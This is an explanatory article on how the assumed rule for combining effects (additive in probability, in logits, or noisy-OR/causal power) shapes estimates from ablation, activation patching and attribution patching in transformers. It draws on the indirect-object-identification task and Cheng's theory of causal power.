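# How the assumed functional form shapes causal effect estimates inside neural networks

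## What ablation and patching measure, and where a functional form enters

Ablation and activation patching are the standard experiments for finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher removes or replaces the part's output, runs the network again, and records how much the answer changes. These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Each experiment yields two numbers, one without the intervention and one with it. Researchers usually want to know how much the part contributes, which requires an assumption about how the contributions of several parts combine. The contributions might add up as probabilities, add up on some other scale, or act like independent chances where one success is enough. Papers rarely state which assumption they use, even though the choice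 changes the conclusions.

### From a prompt to a probability

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. At each position in the text the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token at that position. The layers then act on it in turn. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms whatever has arrived at one position. Neither overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector from the stream's current contents and adds that vector to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,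 write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1}^{ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k),

where h_0 is the encoded input and the other terms are the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs so far. An attention layer's output is in turn the sum of the outputs of its heads. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of the evidence rests, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads.

The terms in the formula depend on one another, so the formula doesn't determine how components combine, even though it is a sum. A head in the ninth layer computes its output from what the first eight layers have added to the stream, so a change to an early term also changes the later ones.

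After the last layer the network rescales the vector at the final position (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities. If the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by 2, the right answer is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, regardless of the probabilities of the other tokens.

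### Mary, John and the store

A task that recurs throughout this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced the model's behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components that work together to produce it. Some of the circuit's 26 heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

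Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a probability ratio of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. So even before any intervention, how well the network seems to perform depends on the measure.

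GPT-2 small is now a very old model, but researchers still use the task. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran it on several newer model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because researchers can vary the names, places and sentence templates one at a time.

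### Removing a component, or swapping it

A component, in what follows, is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on: a head, a neuron, a layer's output, or a direction in the stream that corresponds to some feature of the text. Its activation is the value that it takes on a particular prompt. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with a value that stands for the component's absence. Zero is the obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used an average instead, taken over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that some name belongs here and loses the information about which. (Which replacement best stands for absence is a dispute of its own.)

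Activation patching takes the replacement from a single other run. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the chosen component's activation with the stored one. The network then computes everything downstream as usual. One prompt is the clean input, which produces the behaviour, and the other is the corrupted input, a similar prompt that does not. For the sentence above, a corrupted version might have Mary do the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John", or it might use three different names, so that the sentence no longer has a right answer. The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

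Patching can be done in two directions. Noising runs the clean input with one component set to its corrupted value, which tests whether the behaviour needs what that component carries. Denoising runs the corrupted input with one component set to its clean value, which tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why these tests are not equivalent. If an output requires both A and B, noising A destroys the output, but denoising A does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the output, but noising A has no effect because B still produces it. A researcher who only uses noising will therefore miss both components of a redundant pair, and one who only uses denoising will miss both components of a pair that must work together.

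### The functional form

Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of a set of components S on an input x as

s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is whatever single number the researcher reads off its output, such as a probability or a logit difference. Nothing in this formula assumes a rule of combination. If the right answer has probability 0.55 in one run and 0.10 in another, those are facts about the two runs, and 0.45 is simply the distance between them.

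The assumption enters when a researcher treats 0.45 as *A's contribution*, a property of A that can be compared with B's contribution or added to it. Such a property should not depend on whether B is active. The measured effect of A generally does depend on B, and it stays constant only if the effects of A and B add up in probability. A researcher who treats the change in logits as A's contribution assumes that the effects add up in logits.

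The general version needs a little notation. Write p_0 for the probability of the right answer with both causes absent, p_A and p_B for its probability with one of them present, and p_AB for its probability with both. Let g be some increasing function of p. The two causes are additive on the scale g if

g(p_AB) − g(p_0) = [g(p_A) − g(p_0)] + [g(p_B) − g(p_0)].

The functional form is the rule by which the effects combine. Choosing a g is one way to state such a rule, but not every rule can be stated this way. For example, if A and B each raise the probability alone but cancel out together, no increasing g makes their effects additive. The common measures do correspond to simple choices of g, four of which matter here.

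| Scale g(p) | Joint probability | How the causes behave |
|---|---|---|
| p | p_AB = p_A + p_B − p_0 | Each adds a fixed number of percentage points |
| logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) | odds_AB = odds_A × odds_B / odds_0 | Each multiplies the odds by a fixed factor |
| −ln(1 − p) | 1 − p_AB = (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_0) | Each has its own chance of producing the effect, and one success is enough (noisy-OR) |
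| ln p | p_AB = p_A × p_B / p_0 | All must succeed, and each multiplies the probability by a fixed factor |

"Logit" can mean either the network's raw score for a token or the function in the second row, the logarithm of the odds. When the right answer has only one rival, logit(p) is exactly the right answer's raw score minus the rival's. With a whole vocabulary, logit(p) compares the right answer with all the other tokens together.

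Under noisy-OR (the third row), the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails, including any unnamed background causes. Because the causes act independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Sharon Goldwater's lecture slides on cognitive modelling compare this rule with addition for a background cause of strength w_B and a second cause of strength w_C. Addition gives w_B + w_C, while noisy-OR gives w_B + w_C − w_B·w_C. The subtracted product is the probability that both causes succeed, which addition counts twice.

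The same dependence on scale arises outside neural networks. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the separate increases predicts a joint risk of 1.51%. Multiplying the separate risk ratios, which is equivalent to assuming additivity in ln p, predicts about 5.8%. The observed joint risk is therefore higher than the additive prediction but lower than the multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol also report that, in general, two causes that both have an effect can't be additive on both of these scales, so whether they interact depends on the scale used.

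### Two components, three predictions

Suppose a denoising experiment runs a network on the corrupted input and restores two components, A and B, to their clean values, either separately or together. There are two possible answers, one of them correct. The correct answer has probability 0.10 with neither component restored and 0.55 with either one restored alone. What is its probability with both restored?

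If effects add in probability, each component is worth 0.45, and the joint probability is 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.00.

If the two components add in logits, each multiplies the odds by 11, from 1/9 with neither component to 11/9 with one. With both, the odds are 121/9 and the probability is 121/130, or 0.93. The logit goes from −2.20 to 0.20 to 2.60.

Under noisy-OR, each component multiplies the probability that the answer fails to appear by a fixed factor. That probability is 0.90 with neither component and 0.45 with one, so each component halves it. With both, it is 0.225, so the answer appears with probability 0.775. The fraction by which each component reduces the probability of failure, 0.45/0.90 or one half, is the measure of causal strength that the psychologist Patricia Cheng named causal power.

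The fourth rule fails because each component multiplies the probability by 5.5, and doing that twice gives 3.025, which is too large to be a probability. Single-component results therefore sometimes exclude a functional form, but they can't distinguish among the other three rules, which all fit those results perfectly.

| Effects add in | Worth of A or B alone | Predicted joint probability | Drop in probability when A is then removed |
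|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| logits | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| −ln(1 − p), noisy-OR | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.225 |

The last column shows the effect a second researcher would measure by starting with both components present and removing A. Under the first rule, the second researcher agrees with the first that A adds 0.45 to the probability. Under noisy-OR, the second researcher finds half that effect. The real joint probability need not match any of the three predictions. It could be 0.55, for example, if the second component adds nothing when the first is present.

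The choice of scale affects the size of the scores, and it can also change the ranking of components when researchers average over prompts. For a single prompt and starting point, the ranking is the same on all four scales because they all rise with p. But suppose component C raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 on one prompt and does nothing on another, while D does nothing on the first and raises the second from 0.01 to 0.10. C then has the larger average gain in probability (0.10 against 0.045), but D has the larger average gain in logits (1.20 against 0.42).

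Results also depend on whether patching starts from the clean run (noising) or the corrupted run (denoising). Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by each method and compared the rankings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, with more distant corrupted prompts, the correlation was only 0.15, so the two methods hardly agreed on which heads matter.

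Claims about circuits depend even more on the assumed functional form, because a circuit is a set of components and the usual evidence for it comes from testing them one at a time. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit did. This could not happen if every head made a positive contribution and the contributions simply added up. Wang and colleagues had also been surprised to find that knocking out all the name mover heads at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

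With two components, this is easy to resolve by restoring both and measuring the result. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and far too many larger sets to test. In practice, researchers usually test components one at a time and assume a functional form to estimate their combined effects. The single runs in the example can't justify that choice, because they are equally consistent with results of 1.00, 0.93 and 0.775 for restoring both components, so choosing a form requires other evidence.

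## The case for measuring effects as differences in logits

In the running example, adding effects in logits predicted a joint probability of 0.93. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit scale because transformer components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's) is nearly a linear function of that stream. A component that always writes the same vector therefore shifts the logit difference by the same amount, whatever the other components do, while its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability.

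### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

Write w_r and w_w for the rows of the final matrix that score the right and the wrong answer, h for the final stream, and σ for the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides it. Everything else in the last step is a fixed linear operation that one can fold into the rows, so up to a constant the logit difference is

LD = (w_r − w_w) · h / σ = Σ_c (w_r − w_w) · c / σ,

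where c runs over the encoded input and the output of every head and MLP. Computing the terms of this sum separately is called direct logit attribution. A difference in log-probabilities has the same value as a difference in logits, so all of this applies to it too.

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1. On a prompt that mentions Mary and repeats John's name, it always moves the logit difference by 1 in Mary's favour. If there are only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 7.4. That would raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.07, a gain of 6 percentage points, but a probability of 0.27 to 0.73, a gain of 46 points. A researcher who measured in probability would rate the same contribution nearly eight times as large in the second case.

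A transformer component that instead adds a fixed amount to the probability is harder to imagine. To add 0.20, it would have to write 0.81 logits when the probability starts at 0.40 and 3.27 logits when the probability starts at 0.79. It would have to adjust its output to the logit difference that the other components had already produced. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that some components may do this, and that the argument fails for them.

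The divisor σ is the only term in the formula that lets components affect one another. Suppose the contributions sum to 6 before the division and σ is 2, so the logit difference is 3. If σ stays fixed, deleting a component that supplies 2 of the 6 lowers the logit difference by 1. If the deletion also shrinks σ to 1.8, the remaining 4 become 2.22, and the logit difference falls by only 0.78. The error from treating σ as fixed should usually be small for a single head or neuron, which makes up a small part of the stream.

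### What each metric adds up

The common metrics give different results in the running example. Restoring A or B alone adds 2.40 to the logit difference. Suppose effects add in logits and restoring a third component, C, adds another 2.40.

| Restored | Probability | Gain in logits | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Top answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 → 0.55 | 2.40 | 0.45 | 1.70 | yes |
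| then B | 0.55 → 0.93 | 2.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 | no |
| then C | 0.93 → 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.06 | 0.07 | no |

All three components make the same contribution, but only the logit column shows this. In probability, C seems almost irrelevant, and a researcher who only checked which answer came first would attribute the whole effect to A. Heimersheim and Nanda plot a real case from GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched deeper layers, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and hardly changed elsewhere. The probability jumped around layer 17 and then flattened, although the logit difference rose only modestly around that layer.

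A fifth metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution with the clean run's. It is the sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) × ln(P_clean(t) / P(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Metric | Effects add up if causes... | Where it goes flat | What it can wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | multiply the odds between two chosen answers | nowhere | patches that damage the model and so lower the wrong answer |
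| Log-probability | multiply the right answer's probability | near probability 1 | components that raise all the plausible answers, such as every name |
| Probability | add percentage points | near 0 and near 1 | the same components, and whichever ones act in the middle of the range |
| Rank or accuracy | follow no simple rule | everywhere except at a threshold | the component that happens to push the answer over the threshold |
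| KL divergence | follow no simple rule | near the clean output | components that change any part of the output, relevant or not |

When the clean run gives nearly all its probability to the right answer, the KL divergence is close to minus the log-probability of that answer, so the two metrics behave alike. The KL divergence also treats an improvement on the clean run as a departure from it, so a researcher can't make a circuit look complete by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

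The argument from the residual stream covers a comparison between two tokens, and it extends to averages of logits, which are still linear in the stream. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the original one. But some prompts have many right answers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where every ending from 42 to 99 is valid. They add up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. Converting the valid set's total probability into log-odds would not make the measure linear in the stream, because it involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference beside the logit difference because the probability difference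 always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts where the candidate answers receive very different shares of the total probability.

### The 2023 comparison

The main empirical support for logit differences comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which varied the metric and the corruption method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda used denoising throughout. They corrupted prompts by either replacing a key token with a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or adding random noise to the token's encoding.

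Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. According to an earlier hypothesis, the network retrieves a fact at the last token of the subject, such as the last token of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, at each token position. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by that at the subject's middle tokens. With swapped tokens, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the metric determined which position seemed to matter more.

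The other experiment used the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the right name's logit. Zhang and Nanda patched every head on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping the names, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed one, head 10 in layer 11. The right name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detection was a drop of 0.027, and the head produced a drop of 0.022. When they used three unrelated names instead, the right name's probability in the corrupted run was 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads, while logit difference still detected them.

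This is good evidence against using probability to look for negative components from a low baseline. It is weaker evidence on whether effects add up in logits, because finding a head only requires its score to stand out from the others. The choice of metric also did not always matter most. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, logit difference detected only one of the three name mover heads. Almost every combination of metric and corruption detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

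Newer comparisons give mixed evidence on how much the metric matters. *Weight Patching* (2026) located components in Llama-3.1-8B with the KL divergence and with a measure of similarity between internal vectors, and the two methods highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons. That comparison covers one task and does not test whether the components' effects are additive.

### Patches that only do damage

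Heimersheim and Nanda themselves point out a weakness of logit difference. In the corrupted run, the network usually gives a wrong answer a high probability. A patch that damages the network and pushes its output towards uniform will lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the logit difference without restoring the right answer.

This false positive can be large. In the running example, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.20. A patch that erased the network's preference between the two answers would raise it to 0, a gain of 2.20, which is close to the 2.40 gained by restoring A. With only two possible answers, probability would also give a false positive, since the right answer's probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Probability would avoid this error with a real vocabulary, because if the output became uniform over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, the right answer's probability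 would fall to 0.00002.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of individual answers and recording several metrics for every patch, which takes little extra computation once the network has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched a sound classifier by inserting activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner while the network processed a recording of rain. Patching the MLP in the first block raised the vacuum cleaner's logit from 0.002 to 7.753. Because this is the vacuum cleaner's own logit, damage to the rain class can't explain the increase.

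*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) studies multiple-choice questions on which some components help the correct answer mainly by lowering the logits of the wrong options. It therefore measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options, and separately records whether the correct answer becomes the top one. Suppressing wrong answers and damaging the model can produce the same logit difference, so researchers need the individual logits to distinguish them.

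Checking several metrics protects against mistaking damage for recovery, but single patches still can't show whether effects add in logits.

### Direct effects and total effects

The formula for the logit difference treats each component's output as given, but patching one output can also change the outputs of later components. The patch's effect therefore has two parts. The direct effect goes straight from the component to the final sum. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the component's corrupted output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation and adds its clean output there. The indirect effect passes through later heads and MLPs, and equals the total effect measured by an ordinary patch minus the direct effect.

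The residual-stream argument guarantees additivity only for direct effects, and only approximately, because of σ. Direct effects are easy to compute for every component at once, but they leave out much of what a circuit does. The network computes its prediction from the last position, so a component at an earlier position has no direct effect. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name in the Mary and John circuit affect the prediction by influencing other heads.

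Even when effects are measured in logits, they can fail to add up if they pass through a later head. Suppose the later head adds 4 logits in Mary's favour multiplied by the share of its attention that goes to "Mary". A softmax turns attention scores into shares, and with only two words to attend to, a score of s gives a share of 1 / (1 + e^−s). Two earlier heads, E and F, each raise the score by 3. With neither, the score is 0, the share is 0.50 and the later head adds 2.00 logits. With either one, the share is 0.953 and the later head adds 3.81. With both, the share is 0.998 and it adds 3.99. Alone, E and F each raise the later head's output by 1.81 logits, but together they raise it by 1.99 instead of 3.62.

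Zhang and Nanda's experiments show signs of the same problem. They restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which act through the name movers. When they had corrupted the prompt by swapping names, this recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where the clean run scores 1). When they had corrupted it with noise, the same restoration recovered only 0.49. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the name movers' inputs in other ways. If so, the effect of restoring the heads depended on the state of other components. In GPT-2 XL, they also restored several adjacent MLP layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Across both metrics, the highest joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the highest sum.

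Later layers can also cancel what a component writes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, divided direct effects by total effects for neurons in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. But for two of the neurons that a fast approximation had missed most badly, the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, so later layers had cancelled most of their direct effect. (Kramár and colleagues measured effects in log-probability.)

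Heimersheim and Nanda write that most patching effects are linear and additive in logit space. For total effects, this is a generalisation from experience that the architecture does not guarantee.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Many researchers don't run a separate patch for each component, because there are too many. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a model by DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with a single calculation. If a is a component's activation in the clean run, a′ its corrupted value and M the metric, the estimated effect of noising the component is

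Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the clean run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion: it assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to a′. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a set of components by summing their separate estimates, all taken at the same starting point. It therefore assumes a functional form, which depends on the metric. With logit difference, effects add in logits. Kramár and colleagues use log-probability, so effects multiply the probability. They note that logit difference might suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits, but that it depends on the choice of wrong answer, which may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

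The approximation fails when a later unit is saturated, meaning that its output barely responds to small changes in its input. In the case above, the attention score in the clean run is 6, where the slope of the attention share is only 0.0025. Removing both E and F lowers the score to 0 and the later head's contribution by 1.99 logits, but attribution patching estimates the loss at 4 × 0.0025 × 6, or 0.06 logits. Kramár and colleagues found many real errors of this kind and reduced them by recomputing the attention softmax exactly before applying the linear approximation to the rest of the network.

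Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the case above, the slope is small near a score of 6 but reaches 0.25 at a score of 0. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points (1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6) gives an estimated loss of 1.39 logits, and fifty points give 1.93. Hanna and colleagues adapted the method for finding circuits by blending the encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the full network's behaviour at least as well as those from plain attribution patching. The method also makes it possible to use the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero in the clean run, so that plain attribution patching would score every component at zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path that follows the gradients, again to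 avoid saturated regions.

Cancellation causes a different error. If a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total effect to 0.01, and a researcher who screens components by their estimated total effects will probably discard this one.

Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors on 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest effects, they compared the estimates with real patches and divided the average error by the range of true effects. Attribution patching was off by 7% in the best case and 69% in the worst. Ten steps of integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. For a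 single component, the integrated gradients estimate converges on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so the remaining 64% error suggests either very abrupt changes along the path or some other source of error.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the metric along the full route to the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the patched unit, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is evidence against treating total effects as linear, but it tests the logit view only imperfectly, because their metric was log-probability, which is itself curved near probability 1. They propose a correction that adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives.

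Even perfect estimates of each component's individual effect don't determine their joint effect. When two components change at once, the expansion has an additional cross term, δ_Aᵀ H_AB δ_B, which describes how changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Neither attribution patching nor Zhang and Wang's correction includes this term, and the number of calculations needed to compute it for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components. In the attention case, removing E alone from the clean run causes a drop of exactly 0.18 logits, and so does removing F alone. These drops add up to 0.36 logits, but removing both components causes a drop of 1.99.

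In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on such sums when they study how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are". They measure effects as differences in log-probabilities. They use a gradient method only to rank neurons, then ablate or patch the top-ranked neurons as a group. They enlarge the group until ablating it removes at least half of the network's preference for the right verb and patching it produces at least half the shift that changing the subject's number would. The ranking still depends on a linear approximation, but they measure the group's effect by changing all its neurons at once.

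## The case for noisy-OR and causal power

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed causal power, the measure of strength that goes with noisy-OR, as part of an account of how people judge causes. Her examples are allergies, drugs and headaches, so applying the measure to neural networks borrows it from research on causal learning. For a network component, causal power would be the probability that the component produces the right answer when nothing else does. Using the measure this way also requires the assumptions behind Cheng's formula.

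### The room a cause has to act

The plain difference in probability goes by the name ΔP. For an effect e and a candidate cause c,

ΔP = P(e | c present) − P(e | c absent).

Cheng objects that ΔP mixes up the strength of c with the room that other causes leave for c to act. She illustrates this with an allergy test she took. Her doctor scratched her back in a grid, put a different food on each scratch, and found hives at every spot. She was allergic to the scratches themselves, which produced hives even without food. Hives were therefore certain with or without each food, so ΔP was 0 for every food. The doctor did not conclude that none of the foods caused an allergy. The test was uninformative because the scratches had already produced all the hives there could be.

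Preventive causes have the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher tests a headache drug on people who have no headaches. Neither the drug group nor the placebo group gets any, so ΔP is again 0, but the drug may still work. If everyone in both groups had a headache, a ΔP of 0 would be good evidence that the drug does nothing.

People seem to follow this reasoning. Cheng reports an experiment with Fratianne in which participants saw candidate causes with a ΔP of 0. They judged a candidate to be noncausal if the effect occurred only some of the time, but said they were uncertain if it always occurred. In studies that did not give participants the option to say they were uncertain, they rated such candidates about midway between cause and non-cause.

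The same limit can apply to a component in a network. If the rest of the network already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, restoring one more component can raise that probability by at most 0.01, whatever the component computes.

### Deriving causal power

Let w be the probability that c produces e when c is present. Treat all the other causes together as the background, and let b₁ be the probability that the background produces e when c is present, and b₀ the probability that it does so when c is absent. Without c, only the background can produce the effect:

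P(e | c absent) = b₀.

With c, its chance and the background's combine by noisy-OR:

P(e | c present) = w + b₁ − w·b₁.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ΔP = w(1 − b₁) + (b₁ − b₀).

The last term, b₁ − b₀, is confounding. In Cheng's example, someone notices that mothers who breastfeed are more often absent-minded than mothers who don't. Breastfeeding mothers may also get up more often at night, and lack of sleep could explain the whole difference even if w were 0. The factor 1 − b₁ is the share of cases in which the background has not already produced the effect, so the cause can still make a difference.

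If the background is equally active with and without c, then b₁ and b₀ are both equal to P(e | c absent), and the equation becomes

w = ΔP / (1 − P(e | c absent)).

The causal power of a cause c is the fraction of cases lacking the effect in which introducing c would produce it. Calculating it requires knowing how often the effect occurs without c, but not what the background causes are or how strong each one is.

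A preventive cause stops an effect that would otherwise occur. The effect then requires that the background produce it and that c fail to stop it, so P(e | c present) = b₁(1 − w). With no confounding,

w = −ΔP / P(e | c absent).

Both formulas are older than the theory. *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) notes that they appear in a 1958 article by Sheps as estimates of harmful and beneficial effects. The generative form is Sheps's relative difference, which Khoury and colleagues derived again in 1989 as a measure of susceptibility, from assumptions similar to Cheng's.

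In the running example, denoising A gives a power of 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. What noising A gives depends on the probability with both restored:

| Probability with both restored | ΔP of A, without B → with B | Logit effect of A | Power of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (effects add in probability) | 0.45 → 0.45 | 2.40 → infinite | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| 0.93 (effects add in logits) | 0.45 → 0.38 | 2.40 → 2.40 | 0.50 → 0.85 |
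| 0.775 (noisy-OR) | 0.45 → 0.225 | 2.40 → 1.04 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

If the joint probability is 0.775, A's effect is smaller in both probability and logits when B is present, while its power stays at 0.5. If the joint probability is 0.93, A's effect in logits stays constant and its power changes. Cheng's argument shows what causal strength means when causes act independently in her sense, but it can't show that two attention heads act that way.

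The preventive form would have helped with the head that Zhang and Nanda's probability metric missed on the Mary and John task. That head lowered a probability of 0.03 by 0.022, and dividing the drop by the starting probability gives a preventive power of roughly 0.7. The head might still not have stood out, because the same division would also enlarge the small effects of the other 143 heads.

### What the formula assumes

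Novick and Cheng set out the assumptions behind the derivation. Besides the basic premise that the effect never occurs without a cause, there are four:

| Assumption | What it requires | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent influence | c succeeds equally often whether or not the background does | A match that lights only if there is oxygen |
| No preventive background causes | Nothing unseen stops the effect | A patient who is secretly taking an antidote |
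| Strength unrelated to frequency | c is as likely to produce e when c is common as when it is rare | An antibiotic that stops working as more people take it |
| No confounding | The background is equally active with and without c | Mothers who breastfeed and also sleep less |

*How multiple causes combine* uses three sets of observations about two causes, X and Y, to show how people's inferences might depend on these constraints. If a learner has only seen X and Y together, their contributions are confounded. If the effect occurs with X and Y together but not with Y alone, then on the causal power view the learner may credit the effect to X. If X alone also fails to produce the effect, X and Y can't be acting independently, because the effect needs both.

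Intervening on c deals with confounding more reliably than observing c does, because the researcher decides when c is present. Patching therefore has an advantage over recording which components are active when the network answers correctly. This holds only if the patch changes no other component, which isn't guaranteed.

Preventive background causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the background has a 0.10 chance of producing the right answer and c has a true power of 0.5, but something unseen blocks 40% of right answers. The observed probabilities are then 0.06 without c and 0.33 with it, and the formula gives 0.27 / 0.94, or 0.29. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, points out that if an unobserved cause interferes with c, neither observing c nor intervening on it reveals c's power. Unseen causes that produce the effect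 don't cause this problem, whether c produces the effect or prevents it, as long as they occur independently of c. The power of c can also still be measured if the unseen preventer interferes only with some other cause.

Some network components work against the right answer, including the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the Mary and John circuit. If they are active during a patch, we may underestimate the patched component's causal power.

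### One graph, several strengths

In 2005 Griffiths and Tenenbaum described ΔP and causal power as strengths in the same causal graph under two parameterisations. The graph has a background cause and a candidate cause c, each with an arrow to the effect. It shows which causes matter but not how they combine. Solving for the strength of c gives ΔP if the strengths add in probability, and causal power if they combine by noisy-OR.

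If the strengths add in logits, the strength of c is the change in logits. All three rules involve two observed probabilities and two unknown strengths, so we can't tell from single-component results which rule is right.

Other measures of strength come close to power without being identical to it. *Consilience in Causation*, which compares many of them, includes one by the statistician I. J. Good:

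G = log₂ [(1 − P(e | c absent)) / (1 − P(e | c present))].

Good interpreted G as the weight of evidence against c if e does not occur. In the running example, failure is twice as likely without A as with it, so G is 1 bit.

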